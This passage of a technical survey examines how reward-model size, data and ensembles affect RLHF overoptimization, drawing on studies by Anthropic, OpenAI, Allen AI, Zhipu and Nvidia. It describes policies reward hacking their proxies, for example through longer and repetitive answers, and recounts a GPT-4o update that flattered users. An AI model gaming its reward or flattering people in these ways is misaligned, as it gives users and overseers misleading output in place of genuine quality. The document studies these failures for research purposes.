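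### Anthropic's preference models up to 52B

Anthropic trained a larger reward model the same year. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes seven preference models, its term for reward models, with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Before using human labels, Anthropic trained each one on comparisons made from StackExchange, Reddit and Wikipedia. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) had studied this extra stage as a way to get more out of each human label. It may also have made the 52B model easier to train, but that is a guess.

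Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of size. For the helpfulness data, Bai and colleagues fitted a formula that gives about 72 percent for a model with 100 billion parameters and 80,000 training comparisons. Going from $N_1$ to $N_2$ parameters and from $D_1$ to $D_2$ comparisons changes the predicted accuracy by

$$\Delta = 0.007 \log\frac{N_2}{N_1} + 0.015 \log\frac{D_2}{D_1}$$

The paper doesn't give the base of the logarithm. Doubling the parameters adds about 0.5 points if the logarithm is natural and 0.2 points if it is base 10. In either case, doubling the data adds about twice as much as doubling the parameters. Stiennon and colleagues had found the opposite on summaries, where doubling the size of the reward model added about 1.8 points and doubling the data added about 1.1.

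The two trends give very different estimates of what OpenAI lost by choosing 6B. Going from 6B to 175B takes almost five doublings, which would add about 9 points on the summarization trend but only 1 to 2.4 points on Anthropic's. Both estimates extrapolate well beyond the largest model tested, and to a different dataset. Label noise could explain part of the disagreement, because noisy labels hide some of any real improvement. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for researchers and labelers in the summarization project. Bai and colleagues also trained on the summarization data and found no simple trend, but a sharp change between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters.

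Anthropic's stronger argument for large preference models is robustness, meaning how well their scores hold up while a policy trains against them. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained preference models on each half. They then trained policies of all seven sizes against the first half's models and checked the results with the second half's. The two sets of scores agreed early in training but later diverged, and the model that supplied the rewards gave the higher scores. In one set of runs, every policy trained against a 52B model, and in the other, each trained against a model of its own size. Training against the smaller models eventually produced poor policies, as scored by an independent 52B model.

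This comparison varies the preference model while holding policy size fixed, so it is more informative than accuracy alone. But the judge was another 52B model, which could make the same errors as the 52B model that supplied the rewards and so favor the policies trained against it. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that such shared failures leave these experiments inconclusive. They also found that larger test models separated good policies from bad ones more sharply, but this is evidence about discrimination more than resistance to exploitation.

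Some of Anthropic's RL runs also became unstable, but in its runs smaller models were generally harder to stabilize. Bai and colleagues think this was probably because 52B models had written the answers in the training comparisons, which made a small policy's answers out of distribution for every preference model. The two findings are compatible because OpenAI's difficulty arose earlier, while training the reward model.

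### What changes under GRPO

GRPO has no value function, so OpenAI's worry about starting with a bad one doesn't apply. The the argument that a large reward model takes too much compute and memory is also weaker. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL after pretraining, estimates that dropping a value function as large as the policy frees close to half of a run's memory. With GRPO, a 175B reward model for a 175B policy would add 350 billion operations per token instead of 1,750 billion, and 350 GB of memory instead of 3,150. That is still 29 times the compute and memory the 6B reward model needs. Unstable reward-model training also remains a problem if it makes the scores unreliable.

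Value functions are still used, but they no longer have to start as reward models. In *Le Critique* (2026), the value function starts as a copy of the policy and trains for just 20 steps before RL begins, so the reward model's size and stability don't affect the initial value function. This value function can outperform a group-average baseline when it receives useful information that the policy lacks.

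## Overoptimization and reward-model size: the 2022 OpenAI experiments

Anthropic judged its policies with a reward model that could share the errors of the one used to train them. At OpenAI, Gao, Schulman and Hilton avoided this problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) by treating one reward model's scores as the truth. They could then measure how far the rewards used in training departed from those scores, for reward models of many sizes.

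### A reward model in place of people

The reference model, OpenAI's 6B reward model from InstructGPT, supplies what the paper calls the gold reward. The team took pairs of answers from the policy and always labeled the one with the higher gold score as better. They produced 100,000 comparisons this way, held back 10,000 for testing, and trained smaller proxy reward models on the other 90,000. These proxies had between 3 million (3M) and 3 billion parameters. The team left out two even smaller ones that did little better than chance.

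The team then optimized a 1.2B-parameter policy against each proxy and used the gold model only to score the same answers. Both scores rose at first, but later the proxy reward kept rising while the gold reward fell, which is overoptimization. Measuring the fall with human judges would have been very expensive, because the team needed many labels at many points in each run.

The experiments used two optimization methods, PPO and best-of-$n$ sampling. Most PPO runs had no KL penalty. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the policy writes $n$ answers to a prompt and the proxy picks the one it scores highest, so a larger $n$ means stronger optimization against the proxy. This method does not change the policy's parameters.

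The paper's appendix shows which answers a 12M-parameter proxy scored highest for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, the top one was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, it was a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. A larger set of answers is more likely to include a bad one that the proxy overrates. But out of 30,000 answers, the top one was about potholes and had a gold score of 0.55. Because results for a single question are this erratic, the team fitted its scaling laws to averages over many questions.

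### The two fitted laws

Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimization by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the initial one. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so picking the best of 1,000 answers gives 5.9 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms) and a $d$ of 2.4. The gold reward, counted from the initial policy's average, followed these two formulas:

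$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d)$$

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d)$$

In both formulas, $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold reward rises at first and $\beta$ sets how strongly further optimization erodes the gain. Both numbers depend on the proxy. The team tried several formulas and kept those that fitted best. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$, or about 10 nats. The RL formula has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so it can't be right at the very start of training.

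Gao and colleagues connect the two coefficients with two kinds of error. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing answers with high proxy scores partly means choosing answers whose noise happens to be high. When the noise has a third of the gold score's variance, the gold score rises on average by only three quarters as much as the proxy score. This lowers $\alpha$, but the gold reward still rises whenever the proxy reward does, so noise of this kind can't explain the later fall in gold reward.

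"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the fall, and hence $\beta$, mostly to answers unlike the proxy's training data. A reward model trained on examples in which longer answers were better may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. On this reading, a lower $\beta$ means that the reward model's scores stay reliable on answers further from its training data, which is one of the two things capacity means for RL.

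### Where the peak falls in RL

The RL law gives the point at which training should stop. Its derivative is

$$\frac{dR_{\text{RL}}}{dd} = \alpha - \beta \log d - \beta$$

which equals zero when $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$. The peak is therefore at

$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

At that point $\alpha - \beta \log d^*$ is simply $\beta$, so the height of the peak is $\beta d^*$. Because $\beta$ sits inside an exponential, small changes in it matter a lot. Here are two invented proxies, both with $\alpha = 1$:

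| | $\beta = 0.25$ | $\beta = 0.20$ |
|---|---|---|
| $d$ at the peak | 20.1 | 54.6 |
| Gold reward at the peak | 5.0 | 10.9 |
| Gold reward at $d = 5$ | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Gold reward at $d = 20.1$ | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| Gold reward at $d = 54.6$ | 0 | 10.9 |

Cutting $\beta$ by a fifth more than doubles the peak gain in gold score, though early on, at $d = 5$, the difference is only 13 percent. By the time the policy with the smaller $\beta$ peaks, the other has lost everything it gained. These coefficients only illustrate the formula. A gain of 10.9 would be far too large to be realistic in the paper's units, where gold scores have a standard deviation of 1.

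Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so $d$ grows roughly in proportion to steps. If $d$ grows at the same rate for both policies, the formula implies that the second can train about 2.7 times as long as the first before its answers start getting worse.

Best-of-n sampling is less sensitive to $\beta$. Its law peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ with a height of $\alpha^2/4\beta$, so cutting $\beta$ by a fifth raises both values by 25 percent.

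### What changed with reward-model size

In the RL runs, $\alpha$ was almost the same for every size of proxy, so the team held it constant and fitted only $\beta$, which fell smoothly and roughly linearly with the logarithm of parameter count. With best-of-n sampling, both coefficients changed smoothly with size. Larger proxies gave higher peaks. In *Lecture 9* of the course accompanying his textbook, Lambert says the curves for larger proxies turn over "later and more gently", while those for small ones turn over much more sharply in RL.

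The paper plots its coefficients and peak scores by reward-model size but gives no table. Readers can see the direction of the trend, but they have to estimate from a curve how much higher the score peaks with a 3B proxy than with, say, a 300M one.

Because $\alpha$ is constant across reward-model sizes, a policy trained against a small reward model at first improves about as fast as one trained against a large one, and their performance diverges only as $d$ grows. A short trial run could therefore make a small reward model seem as good as a large one.

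The logarithmic trend can't continue indefinitely. If each doubling of the proxy's size lowers $\beta$ by the same amount, the peak gold reward grows by a larger factor each time. With $\alpha = 1$, lowering $\beta$ from 0.30 to 0.25 raises the peak by 62 percent, and lowering it from 0.25 to 0.20 raises the peak by 118 percent. Eventually $\beta$ would reach zero, and the gold reward would never fall however long training went on. The trend was fitted to proxies of up to 3B parameters, so it is weak evidence of how much a developer would gain by going from 7B to 70B.

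### Data, policy size and other substitutes

More comparisons also raised gold scores and reduced overoptimization, but only above a threshold of about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size stayed close to chance. Larger proxies did not need substantially fewer comparisons to pass the threshold, although the paper notes that other results inside OpenAI contradicted this. Above the threshold, larger proxies generally improved faster with more data. A developer with very few labels would therefore have gained little from a bigger reward model in this setup.

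Training the reward model on new comparisons also helped more than repeating old ones. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a validation loss of 0.686, compared with 0.693 for guessing. Four passes over the same 2,000 gave a loss of 0.684 and did not change the gold score after optimization. A single pass over 8,000 different comparisons lowered the loss to 0.655 and gave a substantially better gold score.

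Gao and colleagues suspected that a proxy reward model's robustness might depend only on its validation loss, so that a small proxy trained on a lot of data would be as robust as a larger one trained on less, provided their losses were equal. They found only weak evidence for this hypothesis. If true, it would be useful because developers can measure validation loss before starting RL.

A 6B policy gained less than the 1.2B policy from training against the same 12M proxy, but it did not exploit the proxy's flaws noticeably sooner. The gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both policies, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly identical. A 3B proxy gave similar results. This fits OpenAI's use of a 6B reward model for a 175B policy, but two policy sizes can't establish a trend, and *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) associates larger policies,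 as well as larger judges, with higher gold ratings.

A KL penalty raised the proxy score the policy reached at a given KL divergence but left the gold score at that divergence unchanged. The penalty only stopped the policy earlier, which a developer could also do by ending the run, so it was no substitute for a better reward model. Gao and colleagues are less confident in this result than in their others because it seemed sensitive to training settings.

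Retraining the reward model during RL looks more promising on paper. Suppose a run covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a fresh reward model for each, and suppose that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and the distances add up. The gold reward at the end is then

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

For the invented proxy with $\beta = 0.25$, four stages would raise the gold reward at $d = 20.1$ from 5.0 to 12.0. The proxy with $\beta = 0.20$ reaches 8.0 without retraining. The team derived this formula from the law but did not test it. It must fail for large $k$ because the law is wrong at very small distances.

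### What the gold model leaves out

The gold model and all the proxies used the GPT-3 architecture and started from OpenAI's pretrained language models. They may have learned similar features and blind spots, which would make the gold model's preferences unusually easy for the proxies to learn. Gao and colleagues give this correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not transfer to human preferences. The largest proxy had half as many parameters as the gold model, so part of the size trend could come from proxies becoming copies of the gold model as they grew, whereas a larger reward model does not become a copy of a person in the same way.

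The labels were also perfectly consistent, unlike those of human labelers, because the answer with the higher gold score always won.

A more basic limitation is that the gold score is correct by definition, so the experiments can't show what happens when labelers prefer answers that merely look good. OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with almost anything, then withdrew it within days. Lambert recounts that the training included a reward model built on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, and that the usual metrics looked good. A larger reward model would have predicted those ratings better, which might well have made the flattery worse.

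### Ensembles of small reward models

If the harm comes from answers that one proxy happens to overrate, combining several small proxies might offset their individual errors. In 2022, someone asked Gao whether ten 10M reward models would beat a single 100M one. Posting as leogao in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a forum summary of the paper, Gao guessed that the ten would do "a lot worse" if they differed only in their data split or shuffling, but added that he hadn't run many such experiments.

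Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, ran a version of the experiment with open models. Their gold model was a 7B reward model trained on human preferences. The policy had 1.4B parameters, and the proxies had 7M, 44M or 1.3B. Each ensemble consisted of five proxies of the same size, trained on the same data with different random seeds, which changed only the starting values of the output layer and the order of the data. In most experiments they also flipped 25 percent of the labels to imitate disagreement between people.

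They combined the five scores in three ways. One takes the mean and another takes the lowest score. The third, uncertainty-weighted optimization, subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

$$R_{\text{UWO}} = \operatorname{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_5) - \lambda \operatorname{var}(R_1, \dots, R_5)$$

Suppose four proxies give an answer scores of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, and a fifth wrongly gives it 3.0. A second answer gets 1.2 from all five. The first answer has the higher mean, 1.4 to 1.2. The second has the higher minimum, 1.2 to 0.9, and the higher uncertainty-weighted score with $\lambda = 0.5$, 1.2 to 1.08.

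With 44M-parameter proxy reward models and best-of-n sampling up to $n = 12{,}500$, ensembles raised the final gold score over single proxies by about 30 percent with clean labels and about 75 percent with noisy ones. Using the ensemble's lowest score or applying an uncertainty penalty eliminated visible overoptimization, but averaging the scores still led to overoptimization when the labels were noisy. With PPO, the first two methods reduced overoptimization, and adding a KL penalty of only 0.01 prevented it. A single proxy needed a KL penalty of 0.2, which noticeably hurt the policy's performance.

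The gold model also compared answers from policies optimized with ensembles and with single proxies of the same size. These are the ensembles' win rates, in percent, with noisy labels:

| Method | Five 7M proxies | Five 44M proxies | Five 1.3B proxies |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, mean | 50.8 | 60.2 | 56.2 |
| PPO, lowest score | 57.9 | 62.2 | 62.9 |
| PPO, uncertainty-weighted | 59.0 | 63.0 | 63.1 |
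| Best-of-n, mean | 57.7 | 57.8 | 72.3 |
| Best-of-n, lowest score | 58.8 | 58.3 | 71.2 |
| Best-of-n, uncertainty-weighted | 61.3 | 58.2 | 73.8 |

The ensembles' advantage didn't shrink as the proxies grew, which supports Coste and colleagues' view that ensembles and larger reward models help separately. It also means the experiment doesn't show that ensembles can replace size. None of the win rates were for five small proxies against one large one, and no single proxy had the 220M parameters that five 44M models have together. Gao was too pessimistic about ensembling in general, but this experiment didn't test his specific guess.

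Policies changed more slowly when training against the 1.3B proxies, so the team doubled those PPO runs from 3,000 steps to 6,000. A larger reward model can therefore increase the number of training steps as well as the compute per step. Among five 44M proxies trained on clean labels, the one with the highest validation loss did not overoptimize in best-of-n sampling, while others with lower losses did. The differences in loss were small, but the result casts some doubt on the idea that reward models with equal loss are equally robust.

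An ensemble of five costs five times as much to score with as one of its members. For the 8B policy in the earlier worked example, the options compare like this:

| Reward model | Scoring one rollout, trillion operations | Weights at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|
| One 7B | 11 | 14 GB |
| Five 7B | 56 | 70 GB |
| One 72B | 115 | 144 GB |

Replacing one 7B model with an ensemble of five would raise the total operations in a step by 17 percent, compared with 39 percent for the 72B model. The five models can also run in parallel on separate, smaller GPUs. Coste and colleagues found little difference between four and five members, so dropping one would save a fifth of the scoring compute with a small loss in performance. They also argue that a larger reward model requires compute-intensive pretraining, while an ensemble requires only several rounds of fine-tuning, which take little compute. That argument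 is weaker now that developers can download pretrained models in many sizes.

The five members of an ensemble may all make the same mistake if they are copies of the same pretrained network. If they all give long answers higher scores, neither taking the lowest score nor penalizing disagreement will correct the error. Some of the single-proxy PPO policies did produce long, repetitive text, including an answer about Seattle's airport that repeatedly called it "a major hub". Length hacking still occurs in current training pipelines. The cautious ensembles avoided the worst of this, so their members' scores for such answers must have differed to some extent. Scores from members built from different pretrained models would probably differ in more useful ways, but making them comparable would take extra work.

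### A 70B gold model and a new law

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias reused the OpenAI paper's design with newer models in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (September 2026), but focused on how much a policy can improve with a given number of comparisons. The gold model is a 70B reward model based on Llama 3.3, and the proxies are Qwen3 models with 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B parameters. Because the gold model comes from a different family and is more than 17 times the size of the largest proxy, there is much less reason to worry that the proxies copy it.

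The theory behind the law starts with choosing the best of $N$ answers. If answer quality follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best answer is better than average by roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2 \log N}$. A policy that always picks the best answer has a KL divergence of about $\log N$ nats from the original policy, so a policy whose divergence is limited to $K$ can gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. This matches the early part of the 2022 curves, where the gold reward rises roughly with $\sqrt{K}$.

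The comparisons impose a second limit. A dataset of $M$ comparisons contains at most $2M$ different answers, and in the theory it carries no information about any others. However large its KL budget, a policy can't do better than choosing the best of the answers that the data covers and that suit the prompt. Together the two limits give

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

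where $p$ is the chance that an answer in the data suits a given prompt. Aouad and colleagues also prove that some policies come within a constant factor of this limit, and they shorten the law to $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$. It implies that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A larger budget risks overoptimization, and a smaller one wastes data.

To test the data half of the law, the team trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold reward each could reach with best-of-n sampling up to $n = 8{,}192$. For the 0.6B proxy without label noise, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2 percent of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0 percent for $\log M$, 80.3 percent for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1 percent for $M$. The peaks clearly grow very slowly with data. The team's test couldn't separate $\sqrt{\log M}$ from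 $\log M$ for this proxy, but favored $\sqrt{\log M}$ for the larger ones.

Returns on data diminish gradually under this law. Going from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million would add about three quarters as much gold reward as going from 600 to 6,000 did. Each of these steps multiplies the cost of labels by ten. The experiment enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts. Some of the measured benefit may therefore come from more varied prompts rather than more comparisons.

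The experiments tested the KL half of the law less strongly. Best-of-n sampling at $n = 8{,}192$ reaches only 8 nats, while $\log 300{,}000$ is 12.6. Taken literally, the short form of the law would make the KL budget the limit for any dataset above about 3,000 comparisons, but the peaks kept rising with more data. The full bound is consistent with this if $p$ is below about half a percent. That is plausible when prompts range from computer code to creative writing, but the team didn't measure $p$.

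The new law has no term for the number of parameters, but size could still matter because Aouad and colleagues fitted a separate line for each proxy, and a larger proxy could have a higher or steeper line. The good fits of 99.2, 98.9 and 97.2 percent for the three sizes show that peaks grow with data in a similar way for each, but they don't show which size has the highest peaks. The paper plots the peaks for each size but doesn't analyze the differences between them.

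The two laws also describe different things, so both could hold at once. The 2022 law describes what happens to one reward model's policy as optimization continues, including the decline after the peak, while the 2026 law describes how the height of the peak changes with data. OpenAI's size trend has some support outside the original setup, since Coste and colleagues found a similar one in best-of-n experiments with proxies up to 1.3B. Nobody has yet checked the trend in RL with this 70B gold model. Aouad and colleagues tested only best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers that imitates RL with a KL penalty, and they leave policy training for future work.

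## Training with small and large scalar reward models: three comparisons

The 2022 experiments treated a reward model's scores as the truth, so they couldn't show whether a larger reward model makes a policy better at solving problems or answering people. Testing this requires training the same policy with reward models of different sizes and comparing the results on benchmarks. Two teams did this in 2024, each with two sizes of scalar reward model, and Nvidia did it in 2025 with four.

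### Tulu 2: 13B against 70B

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) worked with Tulu 2, a family of Llama 2 models fine-tuned by the Allen Institute for AI. Their policy had 13B parameters, and their reward models started from the 13B and 70B versions. At each size, they trained one reward model on UltraFeedback, which has about 61,000 answer pairs rated by GPT-4, and another on a mixture of about 260,000 pairs from six datasets. They then trained the policy separately with each reward model, using PPO for one pass over the UltraFeedback prompts.

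The table compares those policies on GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), AlpacaEval 2 (chat answers judged by a GPT-4 model) and the average of the team's 11 benchmarks. It also shows the gain from best-of-16 sampling without RL.

| Reward model | Best-of-16 gain | GSM8K after PPO | AlpacaEval 2 after PPO | Average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 46.0 | 5.0 | 56.8 |
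| 13B, UltraFeedback | 5.8 | 53.0 | 26.1 | 62.2 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 10.3 | 58.0 | 26.7 | 62.8 |
| 13B, mixture | 7.3 | 51.0 | 25.7 | 61.6 |
| 70B, mixture | 9.5 | 51.5 | 31.6 | 61.8 |

With UltraFeedback, the 70B reward model was much better than the smaller one at picking answers, but the policy trained with it scored only 0.6 points higher on average. Most of that gain came from GSM8K. The score on BIG-Bench Hard, the other reasoning benchmark in the suite, was about a point lower, judging from the published averages.

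The GSM8K gain also depended on the data. With the mixture, the larger reward model added 0.5 points on GSM8K instead of 5, and nearly 6 on AlpacaEval 2 instead of 0.6. Some of this is probably noise, since there is no obvious reason for extra capacity to help arithmetic with one dataset and chat with the other. An appendix lists a run with the same setup as the 13B UltraFeedback one, but with an average of 61.7 instead of the 62.2 in the main results. If these were separate runs, chance alone can produce a difference almost as large as the one between 13B and 70B. Still, an 8B Llama 3 policy also did better with the larger reward model, averaging 65.8 with a 70B reward model and 64.9 with an 8B one.

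The better evidence for using a larger reward model comes from experiments with the KL penalty. In pilot runs, Ivison and colleagues found that a weaker penalty helped with 70B reward models but not with smaller ones, so they set $\beta$ to 0.0325 for 70B and 0.05 for 13B. When they varied $\beta$ for the two UltraFeedback models, the average score dropped sharply at low penalties with the 13B model but much less with the 70B one. This repeats the 2022 result, with ordinary benchmarks in place of a gold model. The AlpacaEval 2 score, however, was highest at the weakest penalty. The team attributes this to GPT-4 both providing the preference labels and judging the responses, so that fitting the labels more closely also raised the judge's scores.

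The 70B model delayed overoptimization but did not prevent it. When the team extended the best run to three passes over the prompts, AlpacaEval 2 scores kept rising, but the GSM8K score peaked after one pass. The score on IFEval, which tests instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum word count, peaked after half a pass.

Ivison and colleagues started the value function as a copy of the reward model, as OpenAI had. If they did the same in the 70B runs, the value function was also five times as large, and part of the small benefit may have come from better advantage estimates. The 70B option would then also need far more compute than running the frozen reward model alone. They recommend a large reward model but add in a footnote that the 13B one does almost as well for anyone short of compute.

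### GLM-4: 9B against 32B

Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, used policies from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI's GLM family. In most experiments, they trained a 9B policy with either a 9B or a 32B reward model. The two reward models had the same training data and nearly the same settings. About 40 percent of the data was general chat, and the rest was mathematics and code. For tasks with a definite answer, the reward models learned to predict whether an answer was correct rather than which of two answers was better.

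The team ran both PPO and GRPO, with different numbers of rollouts per prompt. These are the average scores on four reasoning benchmarks and MMLU, a test of general knowledge, where the starting policy scored 50.7:

| Training | 9B reward model | 32B reward model |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, 4 rollouts | 52.3 | 53.5 |
| GRPO, 4 rollouts | 52.0 | 53.6 |
| PPO, 16 rollouts | 53.0 | 53.6 |
| GRPO, 16 rollouts | 53.1 | 53.9 |

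These gains are small but consistent. The policy trained with the 32B reward model scored higher in all 16 comparisons (four reasoning benchmarks under four training setups), by 1.4 points on average. The benchmarks cover school and competition mathematics, graduate-level science and programming. Because the setups are partial repeats of the same experiment, luck in a single RL run is an unlikely explanation. However, they all used the same two reward models, so the 32B model could still have been better than is typical for its size by chance.

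Raising the number of rollouts from 4 to 16 closed part of the gap. Under GRPO, training with the 9B reward model and sixteen rollouts reached 53.1, compared with 53.6 for the 32B model and four rollouts. By the operation counts used earlier, with the reward model processing the whole rollout, the larger reward model adds about 50 percent to the compute per step, while using sixteen rollouts quadruples it. Hou and colleagues accordingly call a larger reward model cost-effective, though they describe its benefit to the policy as modest and much smaller than its benefit in best-of-$N$ selection.

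Outside reasoning, the larger model did not clearly help. MMLU scores rose in one of the four setups and fell in three. AlignBench tests open-ended answers in Chinese, and the team had removed its mathematics and Chinese reasoning questions. On the remaining questions, the policy trained with the 9B reward model did clearly better. Hou and colleagues suggest that the 32B model may have overfit noise in the human preferences. Ivison and colleagues make a similar guess about one of their own results. On RewardBench's reasoning section, the mixture raised their 13B model's score from 65.0 to 78.1 but lowered their 70B model's from 74.8 to 65.9, and they suspect that the larger model had fitted noisy StackExchange data more closely. Neither team tested the idea, for example by cleaning the labels and training the large model again.

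RL with the 32B reward model improved a 9B policy more than a 200B policy, by an average of 4.4 points versus 1.9 on three reasoning benchmarks. The 200B policy may have had fewer easy mistakes left to correct, or the reward model may have been too weak to detect the ones that remained. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Nemotron-Cascade: four reward models on the same data

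Wang and colleagues at Nvidia published the most detailed comparison in December 2025, as part of the work on the Nemotron-Cascade models. They trained reward models from the 7B, 14B, 32B and 72B versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct on 82,000 preference pairs. About 46,000 pairs came from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two public preference datasets. The team had dropped the HelpSteer3 pairs that annotators rated as equally good.

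The team generated the other pairs, roughly 36,000, to make style a poor guide to quality. A language model rewrote each prompt into a similar one with a different request, and the stronger of two DeepSeek models answered the rewritten prompt. That answer became the rejected one, and the weaker model's answer to the original prompt became the preferred one. A reward model that rewards only polish gets these pairs wrong. Asking the stronger model directly for subtly wrong answers did not work.

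Each reward model made one pass over the data, since longer training brought no improvement. On RewardBench they scored as follows:

| Reward model | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 91.98 | 96.65 | 85.09 | 90.54 | 95.64 |
| 14B | 93.22 | 96.93 | 87.72 | 91.62 | 96.63 |
| 32B | 93.56 | 96.37 | 89.04 | 91.76 | 97.09 |
| 72B | 95.15 | 98.60 | 89.69 | 93.92 | 98.40 |

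The overall score rises with each increase in model size, though by only a third of a point from 14B to 32B. The 72B model makes about 40 percent fewer errors than the 7B model. The largest gain from 7B to 72B, 4.6 points, is in Chat Hard, where many of the worse answers look good on the surface.

The choice of starting model mattered as much as doubling the size. Reward models built on Qwen3-14B, a newer model that can reason before answering, scored 91.72 with reasoning switched off, lower than the 7B model in the table, and 46.38 with it on, which is below chance. Wang and colleagues suspect that Qwen3's training focused on mathematics and code at the expense of general preferences. At 72B, a model with extra pretraining on preference data, called WorldPM, led early on, but the ordinary version later overtook it.

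### The RL comparison

For the RL comparison, Wang and colleagues used a 7B policy, AceReason-Nemotron-1.0-7B, which Nvidia had already trained with RL on mathematics and code. They applied the GRPO recipe they describe for their final models, with 8 rollouts per prompt, a limit of 12,000 tokens per rollout and no KL penalty. They updated the policy once per batch of rollouts, so PPO-style clipping never took effect. The reward model normally received only the final answer, without the reasoning before it. If the policy hit the token limit while still reasoning, the reward model received the whole unfinished text and usually gave it a low score.

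The main test was ArenaHard, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares the policy's answers to 500 difficult user prompts with those of a baseline model. Language model judges tend to favor long, heavily formatted answers. Style control is a statistical correction that estimates how much of a model's win rate comes from length and formatting, and removes it. With style control, the 72B reward model produced the best policy. The score of the policy trained with the 7B reward model depended heavily on whether the correction was applied, which means that much of its apparent improvement came from style. The paper plots these scores but doesn't list them in a table.

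On AIME25, a set of 30 competition problems, the policy trained with the 72B reward model scored around 3 percentage points higher than the one trained with the 7B model, or about one more problem solved. On code benchmarks, the choice of reward model changed the score by less than 1 point.

The larger reward model's advantage in mathematics may come mostly from preventing a drop in the policy's scores. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), the report on the policy, lists scores of 53.6 on AIME25 and 69.0 on AIME24 before this training. In separate runs with the 7B reward model, Wang and colleagues' best checkpoints scored 51.2 to 53.2 on AIME25 and 64.6 to 66.0 on AIME24. Adding 3 points to the AIME25 scores for the larger reward model gives 54 to 56, barely above the starting point. The two reports may have used different evaluation settings, so a gap of a point or two means little, but the drop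 on AIME24 is 3.0 to 4.4 points.

The result on code may also depend on the policy. Nvidia also used the 72B reward model to train a different 8B model, which had been through supervised training but not RL. Its score on the LiveCodeBench v5 programming test rose from 59.2 to about 68.5, although the RL data had no code prompts. Wang and colleagues attribute such gains to shorter, less repetitive answers, which let the model finish its reasoning within the length limit. The AceReason policy had already been through RL on code, so it probably had less room for this kind of improvement.

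Wang and colleagues don't report repeated runs or random seeds for the comparison, though they acknowledge elsewhere that the RL process adds variance. With 500 prompts, an ArenaHard score near 50 has a standard error of roughly 2 points from the choice of prompts alone. The ordering of the 7B and 72B models fits the other evidence, but small differences between neighboring sizes deserve little weight.

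### Longer answers, higher scores

In the training curves, scores from the 7B reward model rose as the policy wrote longer answers, whereas answer length stayed much steadier with the 72B model. Wang and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking. They think smaller reward models respond more to an answer's style than to its quality, which may explain the style effect.

The first part of that is an observation, and the second is an inference. The paper doesn't report a direct test, which would involve padding a set of answers without improving them and measuring how much each reward model's scores rose. The explanation is still plausible because GRPO amplifies small score differences. When eight rollouts are about equally good, even a slight tendency to score longer ones higher can decide their order. The same tendency would matter less in a reward model that could also detect the small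 differences in quality.

The paper's tables don't add support for the claim that a larger reward model reduces the style effect. Style control lowers the ArenaHard score by 2.1 to 5.0 points with the 7B reward model and by 0.9 to 1.7 points with the 72B one. But the 72B figures come from the 8B policy, which scored around 90, where the same shift in preference changes the score by fewer points. In log-odds, which correct for this, the drops are 0.08 to 0.20 with the 7B model and 0.10 to 0.19 with the 72B. The claim therefore rests on the runs that used the same policy for every reward model.

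Adjusting the rewards, like using a larger reward model, can keep answers from growing longer. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that ordinary GRPO training doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers on ArenaHard, from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. Rescaling the rewards to discourage unnecessary length kept the average at 1,178, and the benchmark score still rose from 77.2 to 92.8. Nvidia has since adopted explicit length control too, in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026). Its generative reward model has 235 billion total parameters, but the training still adjusts the model's scores for length and adds a bonus for concise answers of good quality.

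### Stabilizing the 7B reward model

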